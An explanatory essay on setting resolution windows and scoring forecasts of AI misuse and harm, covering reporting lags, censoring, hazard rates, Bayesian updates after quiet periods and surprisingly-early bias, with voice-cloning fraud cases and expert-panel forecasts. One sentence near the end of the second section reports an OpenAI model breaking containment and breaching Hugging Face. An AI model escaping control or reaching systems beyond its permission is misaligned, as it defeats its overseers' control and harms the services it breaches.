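# Choosing resolution windows when judging predictions about AI misuse and harm

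## What a resolution window is, and the dates it must cover

A resolution window is the period in which an event must happen for a prediction to count as having come true. Whoever asks the question sets the last day of that period, the scheduled resolution date, in advance. For example, forecasters might assign a probability to the hypothetical prediction "an AI-assisted fraud will cost one bank more than $100 million by 31 December 2026". After that date, somebody has to decide whether the prediction came true.

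Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, separates events with a fixed time, such as elections or the weather on a given day, from events that can come at any of many moments, such as earthquakes, pandemics and technological milestones. The closing date is obvious for scheduled events. A fraud is unscheduled, so somebody has to choose how long to wait for it, and that choice can decide whether a prediction is judged correct. The distinction is easy to overlook. Metaculus, a large public forecasting platform, does not record it in its data, so *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) had to sort the platform's yes-or-no questions by hand.

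Suppose thieves using a cloned voice steal well over $100 million from the bank's accounts in November 2026. The bank notices in March 2027, the press reports the theft in June 2027, and investigators confirm in 2028 that the voice was synthetic. These are the dates of occurrence, detection, publication and confirmation, and only the date of occurrence has to fall inside the window.

In January 2027 a judge searches for such a fraud, finds none and wrongly records "no", although the theft took place at least a month before the deadline. Even a careful judge could make this mistake, because the data cut-off, the day on which an analyst stops collecting outcomes and starts judging, came before anyone but the thieves knew of the theft. A cut-off in April 2027 would give the same wrong answer unless the bank had chosen to disclose the theft. By July the loss is public, but whether the theft was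 "AI-assisted" is still open to dispute, and only in 2028 can a judge confirm every part of the prediction. The reporting lag, the time from the event to its first appearance in a public source, is seven months.

### Two real frauds with the same problem

The public also waited about seven months to learn of a fraud at Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that fraudsters took €95 million ($108 million) from the bank in a scheme that began in February 2026. The bank's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the group's chief executive, then a phone call in what sounded like the voice of a senior lawyer. Fideuram spotted the irregular transfers quickly, but the story broke only in late September, in the newspaper Corriere della Sera. The only visible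 sign before then was the chairman's resignation in March, for what Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) describes as unspecified personal reasons. A judge working from public sources in the summer of 2026 would therefore have recorded that nothing had happened. Confirmation is still incomplete, because Reuters' account of the cloned voice rests on two unnamed sources and both banks declined to comment.

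The Fideuram case also exposes an ambiguity in the invented forecast, because the $100 million a fraud "costs" a bank could mean the gross sum taken or the net loss after recoveries. According to Il Post, a bank in China returned €40 million at once. More money came back through Portugal, and about €36 million is still missing, or roughly $41 million at the same exchange rate. Fideuram therefore falls well short of the threshold on net loss, but the gross sum met it ten months before the deadline. The forecast has to mean net loss for the example to work, since Fideuram would otherwise have already settled it. Net losses can shrink over time, so a later cut-off can turn a "yes" into a "no" as well as the reverse.

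In a slower case, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people on 5 November 2026. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the indictment alleges that the group used AI to imitate executives and took about $129 million over more than a year and a half. Markus Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (2026), a blog post on the court papers, dates one of the group's emails to 8 October 2024, about 25 months before the announcement. No court has tested these allegations, so confirmation would come later still, if at all. The total is above $100 million but would not satisfy the forecast, because it is spread over many victims, including a Rhode Island bank that lost about $2.68 million.

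### Three reasons a verdict can come too early

In the invented case, the event had happened but had not yet been reported. The judge can allow for late reports by keeping the window and moving the data cut-off to a later day, or by estimating how many reports are still to come from the usual pattern of delay, a technique called nowcasting. Extending the window would be a mistake. If the last day for the theft moved to the end of 2027, a fraud committed in 2027 would also count, and the forecasters would be judged on a different question from the one they were asked.

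Occupational fraud, which employees commit against their own employer, lasts a median of 12 months, according to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the accounting firm Porte Brown's summary of *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. A third of the schemes lasted less than six months and 5% more than five years. The median loss was $40,000 for schemes caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that ran beyond five years. The durations do not carry over to AI fraud, because outsiders using cloned voices work faster than dishonest employees. But if the link between duration and loss holds for AI fraud too, an early cut-off excludes the most expensive cases first, and those are the cases that matter for a forecast about a $100 million loss.

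In other cases, the event has not happened yet. Suppose a forecast runs to the end of 2030 and an analyst wants to judge it in January 2027. Four years of the window remain, so no investigation could settle it. The analyst can wait, or can partially score the forecast on the time that has already passed. Formal scores exist for unfinished cases, including those in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026).

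Some harms have no date. Suppose someone forecast that cloned voices will make customers stop trusting telephone calls from their bank. Trust declines gradually, perhaps unevenly, so a judge who looks for an event will not find one, even after waiting longer or allowing for late reports. Judging this forecast requires a trend in some quantity, such as the share of customers who hang up on a genuine call from their bank, measured before the technology spreads and again at regular intervals.

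Real cases can mix these. The alleged New York scheme consisted of many separate thefts, each with its own date, and investigators may never identify the day its total would have crossed $100 million.

### Cases that are unfinished and cases that are missing

Statisticians dealt with unfinished observation long before anyone forecast AI misuse, mostly in studies of how long people live. Their field, survival analysis, has two terms that are easy to confuse.

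A case is right-censored if the analyst is following it but has not seen its event by the cut-off, and so knows only a lower limit on the event's timing. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) gives the example of a coma patient who has not woken up yet. Lehmann applies the term to forecasts whose outcomes nobody has verified yet. Under right truncation, a case enters the data only if its event came before the cut-off, so slow cases are missing and the analyst does not know how many there are.

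Suppose an analyst wants to know how many banks suffer an AI-assisted fraud within 24 months of starting to accept payment orders by phone. Five banks have started, on different days. Assume that every bank notices a fraud immediately, so late reporting doesn't affect the count. The data cut-off is 31 December 2026, and a bank's follow-up is the time from its start to that day.

| Bank | Start | Follow-up | Fraud by the cut-off | What happens later | Entry in a list of all five banks | Entry in a list of known frauds |
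|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 Jan 2025 | 24 months | after 5 months | – | 5 months | 5 months |
| B | 1 Jan 2025 | 24 months | after 20 months | – | 20 months | 20 months |
| C | 1 Jan 2026 | 12 months | after 8 months | – | 8 months | 8 months |
| D | 1 Jan 2026 | 12 months | none | fraud after 18 months | more than 12 months (right-censored) | missing (right truncation) |
| E | 1 Jul 2026 | 6 months | none | no fraud within 24 months | more than 6 months (right-censored) | missing (right truncation) |

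The true answer is four banks out of five, or 80%. An analyst who drops the unfinished cases, D and E, is left with three banks that all suffered a fraud, and reports 100%. C was followed for no longer than D, and stays in the sample only because its fraud came early. An analyst who keeps D and E but counts them as "no" reports three out of five, or 60%. This treats six months without a fraud at E as if they were 24, and counts D as a "no" half a year before its fraud. E does turn out to be a "no", but nobody could have known that at the cut-off. The first shortcut overestimates the rate and the second underestimates it, so an analyst cannot correct one by switching to the other.

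Someone who has only a list of known frauds leaves out D and E without knowing they exist. The same events can produce censored or truncated data, depending on whether a case enters the records at its start or at its end. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with one set of cases drawn twice. An analyst who enrols banks on their first day gets censored data, while one who relies on press reports of fraud gets truncated data. Databases of drug side effects are also truncated. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* (Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues, 2014) points out that they omit patients whose reaction comes after the day of analysis.

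Truncation makes delays look shorter than they are. The three known frauds in the table came after 11 months on average, and including D's would raise the average to nearly 13. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, consider a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Those whose symptoms began on 20 March must have died in less than 16 days, and those whose symptoms began on 31 March in less than five, however long the disease usually takes to kill. The distortion can be large enough to change policy. Charniga and colleagues cite early estimates of the time from COVID-19 infection to first symptoms, with a mean of 3.49 days before correction for truncation and 4.69 days after it. Based on the uncorrected estimate, a 10-day quarantine would have seemed long enough to cover 99% of cases, compared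 with 14 days based on the corrected one.

How well we can correct for delays depends on how long a period the records span. Seaman and colleagues show that if some delays are longer than that period, we cannot tell from the records alone what share of cases have them. Even when a curve fits the known cases well, there could be a separate group of much slower cases that the records don't cover. For fraud, a list of thefts that banks discovered within a year is compatible with almost any number of thefts that take three years to discover.

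### Hazard rate, calibration and the Brier score

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet, and calculating it makes use of the unfinished cases in the table. The five banks went 5, 20, 8, 12 and 6 months before either a fraud or the cut-off, a total of 51 bank-months. Three frauds in 51 bank-months is a hazard of about 6% a month. D and E count only for the months in which they were observed without a fraud, so the analyst doesn't have to discard them or assume how they end. If that rate held steady for 24 months, about three in four banks would suffer a fraud. This estimate is closer to the truth than either shortcut's, though with five cases some of that is luck.

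A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen. Checking this takes many forecasts and a correct verdict on each. If the judge's cut-off is so early that it misses a third of the events that happened, the 30% forecasts will seem to come true only 20% of the time, and a well-calibrated forecaster will seem to overestimate the risk.

The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gave the invented fraud a 20% chance and another gave it 80%. Under the January 2027 verdict of "no", the first scores 0.04 and the second 0.64. The correct verdict, "yes", would swap their scores. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability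 they believe, but this applies to the verdict the judge will record. Forecasters who expect the judge to stop looking in January therefore do best to state the chance that a fraud happens and comes to light by then, which is smaller than the chance that a fraud happens.

### Windows that never close

These are reasons to be patient, but a forecast with no closing date can never be proved wrong. If the invented forecast said only that "an AI-assisted fraud will cost one bank more than $100 million", its defenders could reply "not yet" in January 2027 and again in January 2047. The claim would also carry almost no information, because any event whose hazard rate stays above some fixed level, however low, becomes nearly certain if the wait is long enough. Moving the closing date only when the answer is about to be "no" has the same effect less visibly, because "yes" is then the only verdict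 that can become final. Late reports don't justify moving the date. A judge can keep 31 December 2026 as the last day for the theft and still accept evidence until a later day, provided that the question's rules named that day at the start. A forecast with a very long, fixed window can be proved wrong, but only after a long wait. The US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California in 2008, and Lehmann sees no way to judge them properly, as published, before 2038, while people who must decide what to build there need an answer now.

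## How window length changes a probability and what a quiet period shows

A longer window gives an event more chances to happen, so a forecaster who thinks the danger is the same every year should still give a higher probability for ten years than for one. To see how much higher, cut the window into many short steps. If the hazard rate is h per year, the chance of getting through a step of d years without the event is about 1 − hd. Multiplying these chances over a window of T years gives a number that approaches exp(−hT) as the steps get shorter. The probability that the event happens within the window is the remainder:

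P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

At a hazard of 4% a year, this comes to 4% for one year, 33% for ten years and 86% for fifty.

The formula works best for events with a long record. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, used a version with yearly steps for natural pandemics. It counted four in the last 100 years, which gives a 33.5% chance of at least one in the next ten years (1 − (1 − 4/100)^10). Even this count depends on the window, because the Spanish flu of 1918–1920 fell just outside the century. Starting the record in 1918 would give five pandemics in about 106 years and raise the probability to 38%. The group's forecasters gave between 10% and 30%, with a combined estimate of 22%.

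### When the hazard changes

If the hazard varies over time, we replace hT with the hazard added up over the window:

P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year and doubles every year. The yearly hazards add up to 31% over five years, and the formula gives a 27% probability of at least one event. An analyst who assumed the hazard stayed at 1% would get 5%. The first three years contribute only 7 of the 31 points, so there is a 93% chance that they pass without an event, even though the hazard in year five is sixteen times the hazard in year one.

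AI is closer to this case than to pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In those three weeks, the evaluator METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability rose from 1.5 hours to 3.1. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. If the hazard grows with what AI can do and how many people use it, a rate estimated from past years will be too low.

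The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th among global risks over two years and 5th over ten. If every risk had a constant hazard, their order by probability would be the same for any window, because a risk with a higher hazard would be more probable over every window. The ranks measure severity, not probability, so they aren't a clean test, but a jump of 25 places is hard to explain unless respondents expect the danger from AI to grow faster than most others.

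### The LEAP forecast of a major harm event

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from the ninth wave, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

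If such an event does happen, the panel's experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these by the 62% chance that it happens gives overall probabilities of 15.5% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Mistaking the 50% for the overall probability by 2035 would overstate the panel's forecast by more than half.

These products are approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. For example, three experts might give the event probabilities of 90%, 60% and 10%, and give 10%, 50% and 90% as the chance that it comes early if it happens. The medians are 60% and 50%, which multiply to 30%, but the experts' own products are 9%, 30% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Real answers are unlikely to be this lopsided, but calculating the error in the 15.5% would require the individual responses. The multiplication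 also assumes that "if it happens" meant "if it happens by 2050". If the experts were also considering later events, the true figures are somewhat higher.

If the hazard were constant from June 2026 to the end of 2050, the 62% would work out at about 4% a year, giving 20% by the end of 2031 and 31% by the end of 2035. The panel's medians imply about 3% a year until the end of 2031, 5% a year for the next four years and 4% a year after that. Because the yearly rate rises only a little and then falls back, a constant hazard fits the medians better than the pace of AI progress would suggest.

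That shape may not be right. In the same survey, experts also forecast a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, and their answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the median expert gave 1%, 5% and 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Some forecasters also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything reached that scale, which could lower the hazard over time.

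### Updating on a quiet period

Suppose no such event has happened by the end of 2031. Unlike some misuse, an event that kills 50 people is hard to miss, so assume that none went undetected. By Bayes' rule, the panel should drop the possibilities that have been ruled out and rescale the rest. It had put 15.5% on an event by 2031, so 84.5% remains, and 46.5 of those points are for an event between 2032 and 2050. The new probability of an event by 2050 is 46.5/84.5, or 55%. If nothing has happened by the end of 2035, the same calculation gives 31/69, or 45%.

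In general, if F(t) is the probability that a forecaster originally gave to an event by time t, the probability of an event by the deadline T after a quiet period up to t is

(F(T) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Most of the fall from 62% to 55% comes from the shorter time remaining. Under the constant 4% hazard, a quiet period until the end of 2031 lowers the probability for 2050 to 53%, although the analyst has learned nothing about how dangerous AI is. Because the hazard is still 4% a year, the probability for a new window as long as the original would again be 62%.

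A quiet period can also change the estimate of the hazard itself, if the analyst was unsure of it. Suppose an analyst thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 12% a year. Five quiet years had a 95% chance under the lower rate and a 55% chance under the higher one. After those years, the analyst should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 37%, which reduces the average hazard from 6.5% to 5% a year. A report on AI timelines by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy starts from the best-known rule for this kind of update, Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year without the event as a failed trial. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. The first trial therefore gets a 50% chance, which would be absurd for a major disaster. The report describes severe problems with the rule and replaces it with a broader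 family of rules in which failures still lower the estimate.

The probability that an event happens in the next year can rise even as the overall probability falls. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, show this with a tourist at a bus stop late at night. There is a 60% chance that the bus is still running, and if it is, it will come within the next half hour, with every five-minute slot equally likely. At first, the chance that it comes in the next five minutes is 10%. After 15 minutes without a bus, the chance that it comes at all has dropped to 43%, but the chance that it comes in the next five minutes has risen to 14%. Similarly, in the panel's forecast, the probability for 2050 falls from 62% to 55% by the end of 2031, while the hazard rises from about 3% a year to 5%.

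### When silence is strong evidence

A quiet period should change our minds more if the forecast had given the event a higher probability of happening in that period. The table compares four forecasts that all give a 62% probability by 2050. The last two are invented.

| How the 62% is spread | Event by end of 2031 | Event by end of 2035 | Event by 2050, if quiet to end of 2031 | Event by 2050, if quiet to end of 2035 |
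|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts' medians | 15.5% | 31% | 55% | 45% |
| Constant hazard | 20% | 31% | 53% | 45% |
| Early: four-fifths by 2031, nine-tenths by 2035 | 50% | 56% | 25% | 14% |
| Late: one-twentieth by 2031, three-twentieths by 2035 | 3% | 9% | 61% | 58% |

By the end of 2031, the early forecast has lost more than half its original probability, while the late one has barely changed. Quoting only "62% by 2050" leaves out how the probability is spread over the years, which a judge would need to know in 2031.

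Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland in which 272 experts judged 24 AI risks for the period from 2025 to 2030. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If the 18 risks were independent and had exactly a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe by the end of 2030 would be 85%, and the chance of none would be 15%. For a sceptic who gave each risk 1%, the chance of none would be 83%. If the period passed without a catastrophe, someone who had found the two views equally credible should then favour the sceptic's by more than five to one.

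But the risks are surely not independent, since a world with one AI catastrophe would probably have several. If they all struck together or not at all, the chance of any catastrophe could be as low as 10%, and we would learn very little from a quiet period. People could also disagree in 2031 about whether a catastrophe had happened, because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts not only more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, but also the collapse of democratic norms or privacy.

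Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) covered attacks before 1 January 2025 that used large language models "in some important way". It opened in September 2023 and resolved "no", with a final forecast of 0.4%. The failure of an event with a 0.4% chance to happen is no reason to worry less about AI cyberattacks. But the final forecast understates how informative the 15 months were, because the probability of any such question drops towards zero as its window runs out without an attack. To measure what a quiet period shows, we need the forecast from its start.

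### Asking for a probability or for a year

Survey questions can fix the year ("how likely is it by year X?") or the probability ("by what year is it 50% likely?"). Answers to both should lie on the same curve of probability over time. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, note that the framings are logically equivalent, but the AI researchers they surveyed in 2016 answered them differently on every prediction question.

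The difference was still there in 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and gave each a framing at random. One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the group that was given probabilities and asked for years, and after 34 years in the group that was given years and asked for probabilities. These combined forecasts involve some statistical fitting, but the gap also appears in the raw answers tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years, while those asked for the probability at 20 years gave a median of 30%.

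This matters to a judge because twenty quiet years would have a 50% chance according to the first group and a 70% chance according to the second, although both groups are random samples of the same researchers. The 2024 paper says that nobody knows which framing is more accurate, and it gives them equal weight.

It is unclear how general the effect is. *Chance date bias*, a page by AI Impacts, the organisation behind these surveys, calls the evidence "modest". AI Impacts found the effect in AI experts and in paid online workers, but had not seen it elsewhere. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) used both framings to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI will have subjective experience, and found no significant difference between the framings (p = .882). The researchers' raw medians for 2100 still differed in the usual direction, at 70%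 when the survey fixed the year and 90% when it fixed the probability. One possible reason is that respondents in the fixed-probability group could not answer "never", so someone who thought the event had a 60% chance of ever happening had no honest answer when asked for the year by which it was 90% likely.

LEAP avoids this problem by asking first whether the event will happen and then when, but its results are easy to misread. In the April–May survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and named 2050 as the median year if that happens. The probability by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%. The overall probability passes 50% in the late 2050s.

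People may also ignore the window. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys describes several versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or something similar, one of which was limited to the next hundred years. The median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. Respondents may think nearly all of the risk falls within a century, or they may have given the same number whatever the period.

Impatience is another source of error. A question about an unscheduled event can resolve "yes" on any day before the deadline, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. Forecasters who want their points sooner therefore have a reason to overstate the chance of "yes". If points lose 5% of their value per year of waiting, and the event would typically come five years before the deadline, a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% does best by stating about 35%. *Time preference effects in forecasting*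 found strong evidence that such preferences affect real forecasts, though apparently not drastically. Half of the forecasts in its sample covered less than 118 days, and the paper predicts larger distortions over longer periods.

### Two common verdicts

If the event has not happened by the end of 2031, that will be only weak evidence against the LEAP panel's forecast, because the panel gave that outcome a probability of 84.5%. A sceptic who had given the event 2% by then would have assigned the quiet period 98%, so the evidence would favour the sceptic by only 1.16 to one. Even if nothing had happened by 2050, the evidence would favour a sceptic who had said 5% over the panel's 62% by only 2.5 to one, which is real evidence but far from a refutation. Stronger evidence requires many forecasts and a way to score them together. A quiet period through 2031 would justify calling a single warning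 wrong if the forecaster had been certain of a disaster by then, and would nearly justify it if the forecaster had said 95%.

We learn something even when the event does not happen. Ten quiet years, ending in 2035, lower the panel's probability for the 2050 deadline from 62% to 45%. Anyone who started with the panel's forecast and still says 62% for that deadline in January 2036 has either ignored those years or has new evidence of danger, which they should state.

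This verdict is defensible in two cases. In the first, the forecast placed nearly all its probability late, as in the table's last row. In the second, the forecaster is confident that the hazard is constant and knows its size. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "moving horizon" in old predictions of AGI, which tended to place it 15 to 25 years away whenever they were made, although the evidence comes from a small dataset. A constant hazard of 3.5% a year would justify this pattern, because the wait for a 50% chance is always 20 years. But the forecaster has to be sure of the 3.5%. Falk and colleagues make a similar point about Sherlock Holmes, who smashes plaster busts because he is certain that one of six contains a pearl. Finding empty busts cannot lower that certainty while one remains unbroken.

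Both verdicts also leave out other evidence from the period without the event. On 12 June 2026, two days after the LEAP survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The panel had given a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The order did not count because the models had already been released, but a forecaster should still raise the probability of a restriction on an initial release. In July, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. A question about 50 deaths or $100 billion can still resolve "no" after an incident like that, but the incident can be a good reason to revise the hazard upwards.

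## Judging a set of forecasts before all their deadlines have passed

Analysts judge many forecasts together because a single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Deadlines in a large set usually vary, so at the data cut-off some have passed and others are still years away. A few questions whose deadlines haven't passed will already have an answer because the event happened early. The verdict on the whole set can depend on how the analyst treats these questions and those still open.

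### How early answers distort the verdict

If a question's deadline hasn't passed, a known answer is nearly always "yes", because a "no" normally can't be confirmed until the deadline. An analyst who uses all the known answers therefore has too many events in the sample, which makes accurate forecasts look too low. Lehmann calls this surprisingly-early bias.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 questions, all asked on the same day, about unrelated events that each have a 30% chance of happening by their deadline. A perfect forecaster says 30% every time. Half the questions have a two-year deadline and half have a ten-year deadline, and any event that happens by its deadline is equally likely to happen at any point in its window. The analyst collects the outcomes known after two years.

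| Deadline | Questions | "Yes" so far | "No" so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 500 | 150 | 350 | 0 |
| Ten years | 500 | 30 | 0 | 470 |

Both shortcuts from the bank example fail here too. Dropping the open questions leaves 180 events out of 530 questions, or 34%, so the forecaster seems to have underestimated the risk. Marking them "no" gives 180 out of 1,000, or 18%, so the forecaster seems to have overestimated it badly. Using only the two-year questions gives the right answer, 150 out of 500, or 30%.

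Two analysts could therefore judge the same forecasts of AI harm on the same day, using the same data, and one could conclude that the warnings were too mild while the other concluded that they were alarmist. The errors can also hide real faults in the forecasts. A forecaster who said 34% every time would look perfect to the analyst who uses all the answers, despite overestimating the risk on every question.

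Lehmann tested the argument with a simulation of 100,000 independent events. Each event had a randomly chosen deadline and its own bell curve for when it would happen. A perfect forecaster knew the curves and stated the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann measured the forecaster's calibration at ten evenly spaced cut-offs. At the first nine, events happened more often than the forecasts implied, even though every stated probability was correct. At the tenth, when every deadline had passed, forecasts and frequencies matched almost exactly.

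The bias also shows up in real data. Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events, covering every yes-or-no question that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the events had a scheduled date after that cut-off. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 raised the measured frequency of "yes" for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points (p < 0.01). That is close to the most we would expect from so few events, since 35 extra "yes" answers among 2,018 could add at most 1.7 points if every question counted equally. A dataset with more long-range questions would have a larger distortion. Metaculus corrects for the bias in its public track record, but outside analysts who download the raw data have to make the correction themselves.

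Surprisingly-early bias comes only from how an analyst assembles the data, so the analyst can remove it afterwards. Impatience, by contrast, changes the probabilities forecasters state.

A "no" can occasionally come early too, if the event becomes impossible. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not have been known by 2025, but her death in 2022 had already settled the answer as "no". Most questions about AI harm can't be settled as "no" early, because no event in 2027 could rule out a disaster in 2029.

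### What a forecaster can gain from the bias

Paleka and colleagues examine how researchers test AI systems as forecasters. To avoid waiting years for results, researchers give a system questions from the past and ask it to answer without later information. But the fact that a question can already be graded sometimes reveals its answer. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the question can already be graded in 2035, the answer must be "yes", because nobody could yet be sure of a "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way.

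Human forecasters could exploit an early cut-off in the same way if they knew its date. In the example with 1,000 questions, the honest forecaster gets an average Brier score of 0.226 on the 530 answered questions. Someone who says 30% on the two-year questions and 100% on the ten-year ones gets 0.198, which is better, because every ten-year question in the sample is a "yes". Kvamme and Borgan (2019) prove the general result in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*. If an analyst drops open cases but keeps early events, the forecast that scores best for any case with too little follow-up is that the event is certain to happen, so the Brier score is no longer proper.

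Kvamme and Borgan came across the problem in data from KKBox, a music streaming service. They wanted to predict when customers would cancel, but could follow them only until 29 January 2017. They trained one model with standard survival analysis. They trained a second on data that left out customers whose follow-up was too short, unless they had already cancelled, so it was bound to predict too many cancellations. A widely used version of the Brier score still ranked the second model above the first at the longest time spans, where it should have performed worst.

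That version of the score relies on reweighting, which *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* describes as a common way to adjust for unfinished cases. If analysts followed only half the cases long enough to see an event at a given time, they count each event seen at that time twice. This works when some comparable cases have enough follow-up to stand in for those that don't. In the example, no ten-year question has been open for more than two years, so no weight could make up for the missing follow-up.

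### Keeping only the questions that are due

Lehmann's remedy is to keep only questions scheduled to resolve before the data cut-off, so that a question's outcome doesn't affect whether it enters the sample. In the example, this excludes the 30 early answers, which are in the data only because they were "yes". Kvamme and Borgan arrive at the same rule for survival data. Their "administrative" Brier score for a given time span counts only the cases that the analyst could have followed for at least that long.

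*An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up* compared four ways of handling patients who drop out before follow-up ends when building models that predict patients' risks. It used partly simulated data and 21 real prediction problems. When sicker patients were more likely to drop out, keeping dropouts only if they had already had the outcome produced models that were poorly calibrated and much worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Leaving out every dropout produced well-calibrated models. The study is about training models, not judging forecasters, but keeping unfinished cases only if the event has already happened is the same mistake in both.

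Paleka and colleagues recommend testing AI forecasters only on questions for which the tester could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) had already applied a similar filter to questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The filter kept only those that were originally due to resolve, and did resolve, between 1 May and 15 August 2024, which left more than 500.

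The filter depends on accurate deadlines. Metaculus warns that the resolution date listed for a question is often only approximate, so an analyst should take the deadline from the question's wording. Some questions also stay open after their deadline because nobody has got round to resolving them. One person who wrote many of Metaculus' AI questions said he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but had not done so 18 months later. An analyst who drops overdue questions introduces a selection effect again, and cannot tell which way it biases the result without looking up the answers.

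On Metaculus, the filter removes 35 of 2,018 events, but it could remove nearly all forecasts of serious AI harm. It would exclude the LEAP panel's forecast for 2050 for another 24 years. The remaining questions would be those with short windows, and being well calibrated over three months is weak evidence of being well calibrated over 20 years.

*ForecastBench* (2024), a running test of AI forecasters, provisionally scores forecasts on open questions by their squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the day before. The justification is that crowds tend to get closer to the truth as the resolution date approaches. This is reasonable when a question has a month left, but when it has 20 years left, the provisional score mostly measures agreement with the crowd, and a forecaster who is right to disagree will have a bad score for years.

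An analyst can also work out what a long-range forecast implies about the time that has already passed. In 2008, the US Geological Survey put the 30-year chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10% in the part of California that includes Ridgecrest. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck there in 2019. Lehmann suggests assuming a constant yearly risk, so that a 10% chance over 30 years becomes 3.8% over the first 11. The analyst can then compare that figure with what happened in all the areas, including the quiet ones, because looking only at the earthquakes that happened would make such forecasts seem too low. The result depends on the assumption of constant risk, so Lehmann considers it better to ask forecasters for a probability for each year instead.

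### Seven answers to 41 questions about AI

Some questions on Metaculus ask when something will happen, and forecasters answer with a probability for every possible date. Several years ago, an analyst reviewed the platform's AI questions and found 41 of this type, seven of which had resolved. Six of the seven events happened before the date by which forecasters had given them a 50% chance of happening, and five of those six happened before the 25% date.

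Taken at face value, this would mean that AI was advancing much faster than forecasters expected. But most of the 41 questions had long horizons, so an event that came late would not have been among the seven. The analyst therefore checked the probability forecasters had given each of the 41 questions of resolving by then. The analyst used forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life, to avoid those made when the answer was already obvious. The third column below gives the number of questions in each group multiplied by the group's lowest and highest probabilities.

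| Forecast chance of resolving by then | Questions | Expected to resolve | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
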